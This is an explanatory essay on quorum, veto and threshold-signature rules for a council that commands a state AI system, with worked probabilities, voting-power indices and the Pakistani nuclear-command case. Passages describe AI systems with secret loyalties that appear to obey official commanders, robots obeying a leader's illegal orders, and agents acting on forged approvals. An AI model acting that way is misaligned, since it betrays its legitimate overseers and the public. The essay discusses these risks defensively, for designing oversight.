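# Quorum, veto and threshold-key rules for a council that commands a state AI system

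## What it means for a council to command an AI system

A state that builds or buys a powerful AI system has to decide whose orders the system obeys. The simplest arrangement is a chain of command with one person at the top. Under shared command, a council takes that person's place, and its members must jointly approve an order before the system acts on it. An order is any instruction that needs the council's approval, including an instruction to stop the system, retrain it or change the keys that control it. Most of the rules such a council could adopt are older than computers. Legislatures vote by majority and require a quorum, some constitutions give one office a veto, missile crews need two officers to launch, and firms that hold digital money often divide the power to sign a payment among several employees. These rules differ in how many people it takes to seize control and how many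 it takes to bring everything to a halt. Rules that require more people to seize control often allow fewer people to cause a halt.

### Why one commander is a problem

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. An AI workforce loyal to one person would end that dependence. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. An AI system provides no such check unless somebody builds one in.

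The danger can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one illustration in the coup report, a government facing a hostile rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have the robots' obedience. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders from him, and he may discover this only later.

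In its report, Forethought recommends that no one person control too many autonomous weapons and sketches two ways to enforce this limit. The first keeps the existing chain of command and gives lower-ranking officers their own small groups of weapons, so a general who wants a large force must go through human subordinates. The second lets a large group of weapons act as a single force but requires several people to approve its orders before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders. Forethought calls these recommendations preliminary and says it is quite unsure which rules would work best.

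Splitting the weapons among officers leaves many people in the field able to refuse an order, and no single safeguard protects the whole force. But according to the same report, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could keep other forces from intervening. The groups would have to be small enough that a handful of like-minded officers could not assemble a decisive force, and small separate groups fight less well together. Joint approval keeps the force whole, which armies will prefer, but anyone who defeats the approval check gains control of all of it. A state could combine the two by having a council approve strategic changes and separate officers command the pieces, though it would then need two sets of procedures.

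Neither arrangement does much about what the report calls secret loyalties. A developer could build a system that appears to obey its official commanders but serves someone else when it matters. An approval rule governs only instructions given through official channels, so Forethought recommends separate measures against this risk, such as auditing the models and their training data and buying military systems from more than one supplier.

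In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario of how advanced AI might develop, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They end up with a superintelligence aligned to an oversight committee of government officials and leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain. AI 2027 treats so much power in one committee as an undesirable part of that ending. Aligning a system to a committee determines whose wishes count, but the system also needs a rule for approving orders to settle what it should do when the committee is evenly split or when three members have locked the rest out of the building.

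### A council of seven

Suppose the council has seven members: the head of government, the defence minister, the chief of the armed forces, the leader of the largest opposition party, a senior judge, the head of the national audit office and the chief engineer of the AI programme. Suppose for now that any four of them can issue a valid order.

Capture happens when one person or bloc gains enough approvals to command the system alone. A bloc is any set of members who act together, by choice or under pressure, and it can exist before anyone conspires. If the head of government appoints the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces and can dismiss them both, this council starts with three members who tend to vote together and need one more approval. The number of seats is therefore a poor guide to safety unless we also know who appoints whom, who can dismiss whom, and whose family is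 within the security service's reach.

Deadlock is the opposite failure, in which too few members approve, or can be reached, to issue any valid order. Honest disagreement, arrests or bad luck can cause it. In 1988 a plane crash killed Pakistan's president, General Zia-ul-Haq, and several senior military leaders (Khan 2019, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*). The consequences of a deadlock depend on what the AI system does when it receives no orders. If it stands idle, the state may be defenceless during an attack. If it keeps following its last instructions, the council can't change them, and anyone who likes them has a reason to keep the council from meeting.

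The custodian is whoever physically or administratively controls the machines that hold the keys, the approval check or the AI system itself. The custodian matters too, though it may have no seat on the council. A ministry that runs the data centre is a custodian, as is a contractor with an administrator's password.

### One order, from proposal to record

Say the head of government wants to move 300 autonomous armoured vehicles from the northern border to the capital for three days.

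The head of government begins with a proposal, and its wording matters because the members will approve a text, not an intention. "Secure the capital" would permit almost anything. A usable order specifies the vehicles, their destination, what they may do there, and when the permission begins and ends, and has a unique serial number. The right to propose is also a power, because if only the head of government has it, the other six members can block his orders but can't initiate any, even one to bring the vehicles back.

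Each member then receives the text and approves or refuses it. An approval is evidence of little more than that somebody used the member's means of approving. If someone has tampered with her device, it may display one text and approve another. She may also approve because someone is threatening her. No later check will catch either problem.

The order next reaches the gate, the software or hardware that checks for valid approval before an order gets to the AI system or takes effect. The gate checks that enough current members approved this exact text, that the serial number hasn't been used before, and that the order is still within its time limits. If any check fails, the order stops. The gate doesn't assess whether the order is wise, and it checks legality only if the state has built that in, for instance by requiring a court's approval alongside the members', which is one way to implement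 the veto that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind.

When the AI system carries out an order, it decides whatever the text left open. If the council approves a movement of vehicles, the system picks the roads, the spacing, and the response to a crowd at a junction. Members depend on the system's training for these details, so the gate should also confirm that the model taking the order is the one the council thinks it commands. Forethought recommends computing a digital fingerprint of a model directly after training, storing it in several safe places and checking it regularly, which would expose later tampering.

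Retraining has to count as an order, because a council that approves every vehicle movement but leaves the training objectives to engineers has less control over the system than they do. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of collective decisions to AI development and finds decisions that outsiders have a stake in at every stage: whether to build the system for a given use, which data to collect, how to label them, which architecture to choose and which objectives to train for. The paper is about democratic participation, not military command, but the list applies here too.

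The last element is the record, which should include the text, the approvals, the refusals and what the system did. Five failed proposals to send armoured vehicles to the capital, for example, are a warning that someone ought to see. The custodian should not be able to edit the record, so people outside the custodian's control must hold copies. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use in the United States, with the legal status of federal records. It also proposes automatic alerts about suspicious AI behaviour to bodies such as courts or congressional committees.

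### How the gate knows who approved

The gate must verify that an approval came from a particular member and covers a particular text, and it does this with digital signatures. Each member has two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. She keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign orders. She gives the public key to everyone, including the gate. Anyone can use the public key to check her signatures, but not to create them.

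A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows how two keys can work in one direction only. Take two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11. Their product, 33, is public, and so is a second number, 3. The private key is 7. It fits because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and finding it requires knowing the two primes. Let the order be the number 4. To sign it, the member raises it to the power of her private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

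4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16.

Her signature is 16. To check it, the gate raises 16 to the public power 3:

16³ = 4,096, remainder 4.

That matches the order, so the gate accepts. If somebody changes the order from 4 to 5 in transit, the check still yields 4, which doesn't match the order, so the gate refuses. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out this private key. Real RSA keys use a product of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can split into its primes in a useful time on existing computers. Real orders are also texts, not small numbers, so the software first reduces the text to a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes beyond recognition if one letter changes, and signs that.

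In the simplest design, the gate stores seven public keys and counts valid signatures from different members. In another, the council has one joint key, and each member holds only part of it. In both designs the gate stores only public keys, which would not help a thief forge an approval.

A custodian who can replace the public keys stored in the gate that checks the council's signatures with seven of his own can issue orders that the gate will accept as valid. The list of public keys therefore needs at least as much protection as the private keys, and changing it is one of the most consequential orders a council can give. Orders also need serial numbers and time limits because signatures don't expire. Without them, anyone who kept a copy of a valid March order to send the vehicles to the capital could use it again in November.

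### Law and practice in late 2026

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, not a statute, governs autonomous weapons, and Forethought points out that the government could rescind the directive at any point. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons, outside some exempt categories, before development and again before fielding. This joint approval covers the weapon itself and does not require a second person to approve the orders a commander later gives it.

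General-purpose AI is subject to even fewer rules. According to the same article, no specific rules cover such systems in the American military, although Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro and in choosing targets during the fighting with Iran. The article lists multi-party authorization of orders as an idea to develop, along with geographical limits on where weapons work and a cap on the autonomous force any one person can command. It suggests the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as a route into law, and acknowledges that some such rules would slow adoption while rivals press ahead.

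Pakistan's nuclear command is an older case of formal command by committee, and it is instructive because outsiders cannot say with confidence what the committee's decision rule is. President Pervez Musharraf announced the National Command Authority in February 2000. According to Khan, a former brigadier in the Pakistani army, after a 2010 law it consisted of the prime minister as chairman, four ministers and four military chiefs, with the general who heads the Strategic Plans Division as secretary. That division, a military body, runs the arsenal from day to day.

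There are three accounts of how this council decides. Dawn's *NCA to decide on use of N-weapons* (2003) cites official sources who said that the authority could use nuclear weapons only by unanimous decision, and that no individual, including the president, could order their use, whereas in India the prime minister could. The Indian outlet The Wire wrote much later that Pakistan's prime minister held a casting vote. A casting vote breaks ties, so it implies something like majority voting and would have no effect under unanimity. A 2007 ordinance, as Khan reports it, vested all the authority's powers in its chairman, who could delegate them to the head of the Strategic Plans Division or anyone else he chose. Read literally, that makes the other members advisers. The rule may have changed between these dates, but the first version lets any member block a launch, the second lets a majority order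 one, and the third lets a single person order one.

Custody further complicates the question of who commands. Khan thinks it likely that Pakistani warheads carry built-in codes, and that a weapon works only after the authority approves its use and the Strategic Plans Division releases the codes. The division would then both hold the weapons and control the codes needed to use them. Khan judges that the military leadership has kept effective control of the command system since 1977, through several civilian governments.

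The membership of Pakistan's National Command Authority has just changed. A constitutional amendment of 2025 abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and made the army chief, Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well. On 20 August 2026 both houses of parliament amended the authority's law to match, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's text of the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) backdates the change to 27 November 2025 and replaces each mention of the chairman with the army chief in his new role. A new officer, the Commander of the National Strategic Command, also gains a seat, as Abbasi reports in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure*. The prime minister appoints that commander on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces, according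 to StratNews Global's *Pakistan Sets Up National Strategic Command, All Nukes Under One Umbrella*. One member of the council thus recommends another, so a bloc can form even though each member keeps a separate vote.

Commentators disagree about how this affected the power to launch. The Wire claims the decision now rests on Munir's personal judgment. A writer in Asia Times calls the new command organizational housekeeping and says the highest authority remains civilian. StratNews Global, citing Dawn, reports that the body under the prime minister keeps the final authority to use nuclear weapons while operational control of the forces passes to the new commander. This last account could be right even if the other two are overstated, because the prime minister's council can have the final say in law while the officers who hold the codes and the launchers answer to someone else.

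## How many members can seize the system and how many can freeze it

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n members can issue a valid order. Blocking an order takes n − k + 1 members, because that leaves only k − 1 others to approve it. On a council of seven with a threshold of four, four members can command and four can block. If the threshold rises to five, five members are needed to command but only three to block.

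The two numbers always have the same sum:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

In a council of seven, the number of members needed to seize the system and the number needed to freeze it add up to eight. If the council raises its threshold by one, seizing the system takes one more member and freezing it takes one fewer. The sum rises only when the council adds members, by one for each.

A majority rule requires more than half the members to approve a command, so on a council of seven, four members can seize the system and four can freeze it. Under unanimity, a captor needs all seven members, but any one of them can freeze the system. A 1-of-7 rule almost never deadlocks, but it lets each member command the system alone.

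Unless the council sets a different threshold for stopping the system, an order to stop it needs k approvals like any other order, so a blocking group can also keep it running.

### How many bad members a council can survive

Preventing only capture or only deadlock is easy, as Cachin and Tackmann observed in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) about networks of computers that have to agree. A gate that rejects every order can't be captured, and a gate that accepts every order never deadlocks. Preventing both is hard when some members work for somebody else.

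Suppose a captor controls c members. They sign whatever he wants and refuse whatever the others want. Another a members are absent. The captor must fall short of the threshold, so k has to be at least c + 1. The loyal members who are present must be able to reach it, so k can be at most n − c − a. Some threshold satisfies both conditions only if c + 1 ≤ n − c − a, which rearranges to

n ≥ 2c + a + 1.

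If three of the seven members are captured, the only threshold that works is four, and only if nobody is absent. If two are captured and one is absent, a threshold of three or four works. If three are captured and one is absent, no threshold works for seven members, and the council would need eight.

Each captured member counts twice in the formula because she adds an approval to the captor's side and takes one from the other members. An absent member counts once. This is why a council needs fewer members to survive key theft than treachery. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. He noted that such a scheme can still work when half the pieces are destroyed and security breaches expose all but one of the rest. With seven pieces and a threshold of four, three pieces can be destroyed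 and a thief can copy three of the other four. The four remaining owners can still act, because copying a piece doesn't stop its owner from using it. A council would need ten members to survive three captured members and three absent ones.

### Two valid orders at once

With a threshold of three, a seven-member council could withstand two captured members and two absent ones, but two separate groups of three could sign conflicting orders that were both valid. The head of government, the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces could sign an order number 41 that sends the vehicles to the capital, while the opposition leader, the judge and the auditor sign another order number 41 that keeps them at the border.

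If any k of a council's n members can command the system, two separate groups can each do so whenever 2k is at most n. To prevent this, the threshold has to exceed half the council. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, a survey of ways to measure influence in committees, defines a rule as "proper" if the members left out of a winning group cannot win themselves, and "strong" if, whenever one side of a split lacks the votes to win, the other side has them. The 3-of-7 rule is strong but not proper. The 5-of-7 rule is proper but not strong, since neither side of a four-to-three split can act. If members have equal votes, only a bare majority of an odd-sized council is both.

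A state with a single gate can settle a conflict between two orders numbered 41 by accepting whichever arrives first and rejecting the other as a repeat. But a state may want several gates, say one in the capital and one with the northern forces, so that a cut cable doesn't end its control over half the army. During a coup or a war the gates may be unable to communicate, and each could accept a different order 41.

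A majority threshold prevents two conflicting orders from both being valid only if nobody signs both. Any two groups of k members, drawn from n, share at least 2k − n people. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the groups may share only one person, and if she signs both orders, both are valid. If up to d members might sign both, 2k − n must be greater than d, so that at least one honest member belongs to both groups and will refuse the second order.

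| Rule for seven members | Members who can command | Members who can block | Fewest members that two approving groups share | Double signers it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0 | none, and needs none to fail |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Computer scientists met this problem when storing copies of data. A service keeps the same record on several servers in case some fail. One user writes an update to one group of servers, called a quorum, and a later user reads from another. This use of the word is related to the legislative one but different. If the two quorums share no server, the reader may see an outdated record. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) also covers servers that return false data, a kind of Byzantine failure. The version closest to a council's signed orders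 uses digitally signed data, so a faulty server can suppress an update but can't alter one without detection. Any two quorums must then share at least one working server, and there must be enough working servers to form a quorum when the faulty ones don't respond.

Let f be the number of faulty members, who may sign twice or refuse to sign. The council can act without them only if k ≤ n − f. Contradictory orders are impossible only if 2k − n > f. Putting the largest permitted k into the second condition gives

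2(n − f) − n > f, so n > 3f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

No voting rule can beat this limit. Suppose a council has three blocs, A, B and C, any one of which might be captured. The council must be able to act without A, so B and C together must be enough to issue an order. It must also be able to act without B, so A and C together must be enough. If C, the only bloc in both groups, is captured, it can sign one order with B and a contradictory one with A.

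For a council of n members, f of them faulty, Malkhi and Reiter's quorums have ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ members, rounded up. Seven members with two faulty ones therefore need a quorum of five. If there is one reliable gate, 4-of-7 withstands three captured members. If there are several gates that can't communicate with each other, 5-of-7 withstands two, and withstanding three takes ten members and a threshold of seven. Absences raise the requirement to n ≥ 3f + 2a + 1, where a is the number of absent members, so a council of seven can withstand one faulty member and one absent one.

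Signatures help keep these numbers low. Suppose a fire destroys a gate, and its replacement must get the last valid order from the members. If they send the signed text, a liar can only withhold it. If they answer from memory over the telephone, the gate should accept an answer only if more members give it than could be lying. Malkhi and Reiter showed that unsigned data of this kind requires n > 4f, so seven members could tolerate one liar instead of two.

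### The odds for seven members

Conditions of this kind establish whether a council survives a given number of failures. They don't show how likely that number is. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of being captured and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when an order is needed, and that all these events are independent. The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate. The chance that at least m of n members fail, when each fails with probability p, is

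P = Σ (from j = m to n) of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For capture, m is k. For deadlock, m is n − k + 1. Under 4-of-7 there are 35 ways to pick exactly four captured members, and each has probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.0000729. Together they come to about 0.255%, and the cases with five, six or seven captured members raise the total to 0.27%.

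| Rule | Capture | Deadlock from unavailable members | Deadlock if captured members also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 2.8% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0006% | 15% | 40% |
| 7-of-7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 77% |

Moving from four approvals to five makes capture about 15 times less likely and deadlock about 9 times more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each failure does. A deadlock may end when a sleeping or travelling member becomes available, whereas a captor with a valid majority can order the system to accept a new list of members. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat above a majority, but not to require unanimity, which in this example would cause deadlock more than half the time even if nobody refused an order for tactical reasons. These figures assume that the threshold stays fixed when members are absent;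 the odds are different if the rule counts only members who are present.

The third column is too optimistic because it assumes that a captured member signs the captor's orders but otherwise turns up and does her job. The last column assumes that captured members also refuse other people's orders. Each member is then unavailable to an honest majority with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and deadlock under 4-of-7 becomes about ten times as likely.

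A larger council is not automatically safer, even with independent members. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to PBFT, a standard method by which a group of computers reaches agreement even if some of them misbehave. A group of five computers was safer than a group of seven. It was also 42 to 60 times safer than a group of four, but 1.67 times as likely to halt. The differences in safety come from the quorum sizes. Four computers use quorums of three, any two of which share at least two members, so two bad computers can cause a contradiction. Five computers use quorums of four, and seven use quorums of five. In both cases any two quorums share at least three members, so a contradiction takes three bad computers, but there are 10 ways to choose three out of five and 35 ways to choose three out of seven. Five computers are more likely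 to halt than four because two failures halt either group, and five computers contain 10 pairs while four contain 6.

The same pattern holds with the 10% figures. The probability of three or more double signers is 0.86% on a council of five and 2.6% on a council of seven. But the five-member council, which needs four approvals, deadlocks 8.1% of the time, while the seven-member council, which needs five, deadlocks 2.6% of the time.

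### When members share a patron

The tiny capture probabilities come from multiplying 0.1 by itself several times, which is valid only if the members' captures are independent. On this council they are not, because the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces owe their posts to the head of government. Suppose these three already serve one patron, either the head of government or somebody who controls him, and the other four members are still independent, each with a 10% chance of capture.

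| Rule | Further members the patron needs | Chance that he gets them | Chance of capture if all seven are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 0.018% |
| 6-of-7 | 3 of 4 | 0.37% | 0.0006% |
| 7-of-7 | 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Under 4-of-7, the patron is more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the independent calculation suggests. His three members can also freeze a 5-of-7 council at any time, and a 4-of-7 council whenever one of the other four is unavailable, which is again 34% of the time.

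Adding seats doesn't fix this. If everyone is independent, a council of thirteen with a threshold of seven has a capture probability of about 0.01%, much lower than for the council of seven. But the larger council is more dangerous if the patron holds six seats, which leaves him one short of a majority, as he was with three seats out of seven. His chance of finding the last vote is then 52%, because he has seven people to try instead of four.

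Some events could affect every member at once. If there is a 1% chance that the service guarding all the members turns against them, the probability of capture is at least 1% under every threshold, including unanimity. That is 100,000 times the probability shown for unanimity in the table. A higher threshold would not protect against such an event, but giving members guards from different services might.

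Malkhi and Reiter noted in 1998 that servers close together, or under the same administration, may be captured together, and that identical hardware and software may have a common weakness. Their theory therefore starts from a list of the sets of servers that might fail together. The general condition, as Cachin and Tackmann put it, is that no three sets on the list cover the whole membership. This becomes n > 3f when the list contains every set of f members.

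Suppose the three members of the executive may fail together, and each of the other four may fail alone. Any three of these possible failures cover at most five of the seven members, so a workable rule exists, even though a rule that counts each member equally couldn't tolerate three members failing together. Malkhi and Reiter's construction treats each group that may fail together as a single unit. The council then has five institutions, with the executive counting as one, and an order needs approval from four of them. No single institution can command or freeze the system, and one that signs two contradictory orders can't get both approved.

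One drawback is that two institutions can now stop everything, even a pair as modest as the auditor and the chief engineer. Another is that four unelected or opposition members could command the system without the government's approval. Whether that is legitimate matters in a constitution, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

For some lists of feared groups, no rule exists. Suppose the opposition leader fears a bloc of the three executive members, the head of government fears a bloc of the opposition leader, the judge and the auditor, and both distrust the engineer. Those three sets cover all seven members. Council members who distrust each other may want to keep separate lists, as participants can in the networks Cachin and Tackmann study, but the lists can't differ freely. Cachin and Tackmann cite an analysis of Ripple, a cryptocurrency network whose validators each choose whom to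 trust, which found that the network could get stuck unless all validators chose the same list. A council with a single gate needs one rule anyway, so its founders have to agree on one list of feared groups.

A milder approach keeps the head count but also requires approvals to come from different groups. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks the actions of AI agents in cloud computing before they take effect. It uses seven software evaluators in five classes, such as policy, risk and simulation. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three classes, and for protected resources some classes also get a veto. A council could use the same counting rule, but He and Yu tested it on 10,000 synthetic requests and assumed that the evaluators were uncompromised, so we can learn little from their results about bribed or frightened people.

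If the council of seven required four approvals from at least three of its five institutions, the patron's three members and one outsider would no longer suffice, since they represent only two institutions. He would need two outsiders, and his chance of getting them would be 5.2%, the same as under 5-of-7. Unavailable members would deadlock the council only 0.54% of the time, compared with 2.6% under 5-of-7. His three members couldn't freeze the council, because the four outsiders come from four institutions and can act without them. But the four outsiders could also seize the system together. If all seven members were independent, the probability of capture would be 0.24%, about 14 times that under 5-of-7. The rule is better than 5-of-7 if the founders have correctly identified the likely bloc.

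Drawing members from separate institutions protects the council only to the extent that they can't all be pressured or compromised in the same way. A judge and an auditor may be less independent than their titles suggest if the same president appointed them, they live in the same guarded compound, and they sign on the same model of phone.

Keys can undo the separation too. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the term "authority cut" for the smallest number of signers whose approval is enough, which is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. They gave AI agents signed claims, such as the approval of a $100 expense, some of which were false, and varied how many signers an attacker controlled. In one experiment with the model Llama 4 Maverick, no false claim led to action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, and every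 false claim did when the attacker controlled enough. The result is this sharp partly because two other models were excluded after failing the pilot's behavioural checks, and partly because the software is designed to refuse invalid approvals and can't detect a false claim with a valid one. Zhu and colleagues stress that this limit doesn't hold if signers share credentials. If the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces both leave their signing devices with the same aide, that aide, who has no seat on the council, controls two of the seven approvals.

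### Members with unequal votes

Some councils give a few members more votes than others. Suppose a council of seven gives the head of government three votes and everyone else one, and an order needs five of the nine votes. Five votes can command the system and five can block an order, so the two thresholds still add up to one more than the total number of votes. But it takes fewer people to seize or freeze the system. With one vote each and a simple majority, either would take four people. Here the head of government needs only two colleagues, and both could be his own appointees.

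Votes are a poor measure of influence, and voting theory offers two standard replacements. The Penrose-Banzhaf index asks how often a member's vote changes the result. Take every combination of yes and no among the other members, count those in which her approval turns a losing group into a winning one, and divide by the number of combinations:

index = (combinations in which she is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹.

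For any one member, the other six can approve or reject in 64 combinations. The head of government is decisive when two, three or four of the others approve, which happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 combinations, or 78%. An ordinary member is decisive in 10, or 16%. The head of government therefore has three times as many votes as an ordinary member but is decisive five times as often.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the other index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. It considers every order in which the members could approve one by one. The member whose approval first reaches the required total is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of orders in which he is pivotal. The head of government is pivotal if he approves third, fourth or fifth of the seven, so his index is 3/7, or 43%. The other six divide the remaining 57% equally,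 at 9.5% each. The indices differ because the first treats all combinations of members as equally likely, while this one treats all orders of approval as equally likely. Both show that his extra votes increase his power more than proportionally.

A member's share of the votes can also greatly overstate its power. In Napel's example, three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes under simple majority. Any two of them win, so all three have the same power. In the early European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed twelve. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts 42 instances in which a country is decisive: 10 each for the three large countries, 6 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could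 never add up to eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* recounts how John Banzhaf used his index to challenge the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, where votes were weighted by population. Three members had 31, 31 and 28 votes, and any two of them made a majority, so North Hempstead's 21 votes never affected a decision. A later county law measured a supervisor's voting power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote, as a federal court describes in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (OpenJurist). A state could apply the same test to an AI council before it starts work, to avoid seating an auditor whose vote reassures the public but can never be decisive.

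The indices also work for rules that mention no votes. In the United States a bill needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. *Voting Strength in the Finnish Parliament 1951—1966* (Sänkiaho, 1970) reports that the House, the Senate and the president share power in the ratio 5:5:2, and that the ratio for a single congressman, a single senator and the president is 2:9:350.

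The council rule requiring four approvals from at least three institutions is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each of the three executive members has two votes, each of the four outsiders has three, and approval takes ten of the eighteen. An executive member is decisive in 25% of the possible combinations of the other members' votes and an outsider in 34%, compared with 31% for everyone under plain 4-of-7. The weighted version is easier to explain to a legislature but also easier to attack, because the head of government would have to accept fewer votes than the auditor.

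These calculations share the weakness of the first probability table. Napel points out that the Penrose-Banzhaf index treats each member as equally likely to vote either way and independent of the rest, so it leaves out common loyalties. Under plain 4-of-7, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each member one seventh of the voting power, so the three executive members together have 43%. If they always vote together, they act as one member with three votes alongside four members with one vote each. The bloc is pivotal if it comes second, third or fourth among the five, so its share rises to 60% and each outsider's falls from 14% to 10%. The executive gains this power without any change to the voting rule, which is a reason to calculate the index for the blocs likely to form as well as for individual seats.

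## Unanimity and the veto

If we only count who can seize or freeze a council, we treat each member's vote as fixed. But the voting rule affects which orders members will accept, what they ask for in return, and whether they act on their own doubts. These effects are strongest under unanimity, where one refusal stops an order.

### The harm of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which decisions the group will face. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she suffers when others adopt decisions against her wishes. They fall as the number of required approvals rises, and under unanimity they reach zero, because she can refuse anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort that members spend reaching agreement. They rise with the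 threshold, most steeply near unanimity. The best threshold k is the one with the lowest total:

total cost(k) = external cost(k) + decision cost(k).

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. They added the harm a member could expect from decisions made against their wishes to the effort of reaching agreement. That total could be lowest at any threshold, and a high threshold makes sense for decisions that could do a member great harm.

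An order that passes unanimously leaves no member worse off in her own judgment, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The guarantee covers only the people who vote, so seven officials can agree on an order that harms everyone else in the country.

The political scientist Douglas Rae pointed out in 1969 that a member also loses when the others block an order she wants. He counted both disappointments, and Michael Taylor supplied a proof the same year. The Rae-Taylor theorem shows that simple majority rule makes disappointment least likely if members are independent, are equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, and mind both kinds of disappointment equally. For one member of the council of seven, counting the 64 combinations of the others' votes gives these probabilities:

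| Rule | An order passes against her wishes | An order she wants fails | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 32.8% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| 4-of-7 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 34.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 5.5% | 32.8% | 38.3% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.8% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| 7-of-7 | 0% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

Majority rule is no longer a council member's best choice if an unwanted order is more than 1⅓ times as bad for her as the blocking of an order she wants. Above that ratio she should prefer 5-of-7, above 2.5 she should prefer 6-of-7, and only above six should she prefer unanimity. The time and effort of reaching a decision, which this calculation leaves out, would raise all three ratios.

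Blocking an order can do great harm if the AI system keeps following its last instructions. Suppose the 300 armoured vehicles are already in the capital under an order with no end date. Under unanimity, one member who wants them there can block their withdrawal, and the other six suffer a harm that Buchanan and Tullock's curve shows as zero. Unanimity protects members against new orders, so its overall protection depends on the orders already in force.

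### The price of the last approval

Unanimity creates a holdout problem because no member's approval can be replaced by another's. Suppose six members each value an order at 10 units, measured in whatever they care about, and the seventh, the auditor, is indifferent to it. She can demand concessions worth almost 60 units for her approval, and the six would still gain by agreeing. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the six would proceed without her. Even if only three members wanted the order and the other four were indifferent, the three would need only one more approval. The four would compete to provide it, so they could demand almost nothing in return.

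With two holdouts, an agreement that would benefit everyone can fail. If five members value the order at 10 units each and two indifferent members each demand 30, the demands total 60 units, but only 50 are available. Each of the two also has a reason to sign last, when hers is the only approval missing.

A member with a veto may ask for something other than a bribe in return for consent. The defence minister might want a larger budget, or the opposition leader a seat on another committee. The auditor might insist that the vehicles leave the capital after one day instead of three, which could improve the order. A voting rule can't distinguish these demands, because the same veto that lets a member extort a payment also lets a member protect a minority. Recording every change to an order's text and who requested it can help a little, but the record won't include promises made in private.

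In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim about decision costs. Groups of participants bargained under either majority or unanimity rule, and delay cost them money. Individual participants rejected offers more often under unanimity, which added to the delay that arises because everyone has to agree.

A made-up example separates the two effects. One member of a council of seven proposes a deal, and each of the others independently has an 80% chance of accepting it. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the proposer needs three of the other six to accept, which happens 98% of the time. Under unanimity, all six accept only 26% of the time, so agreement takes nearly four rounds on average. If unanimity also makes members choosier and their acceptance rate drops to 70%, only 12% of proposals pass and the average rises to more than eight rounds.

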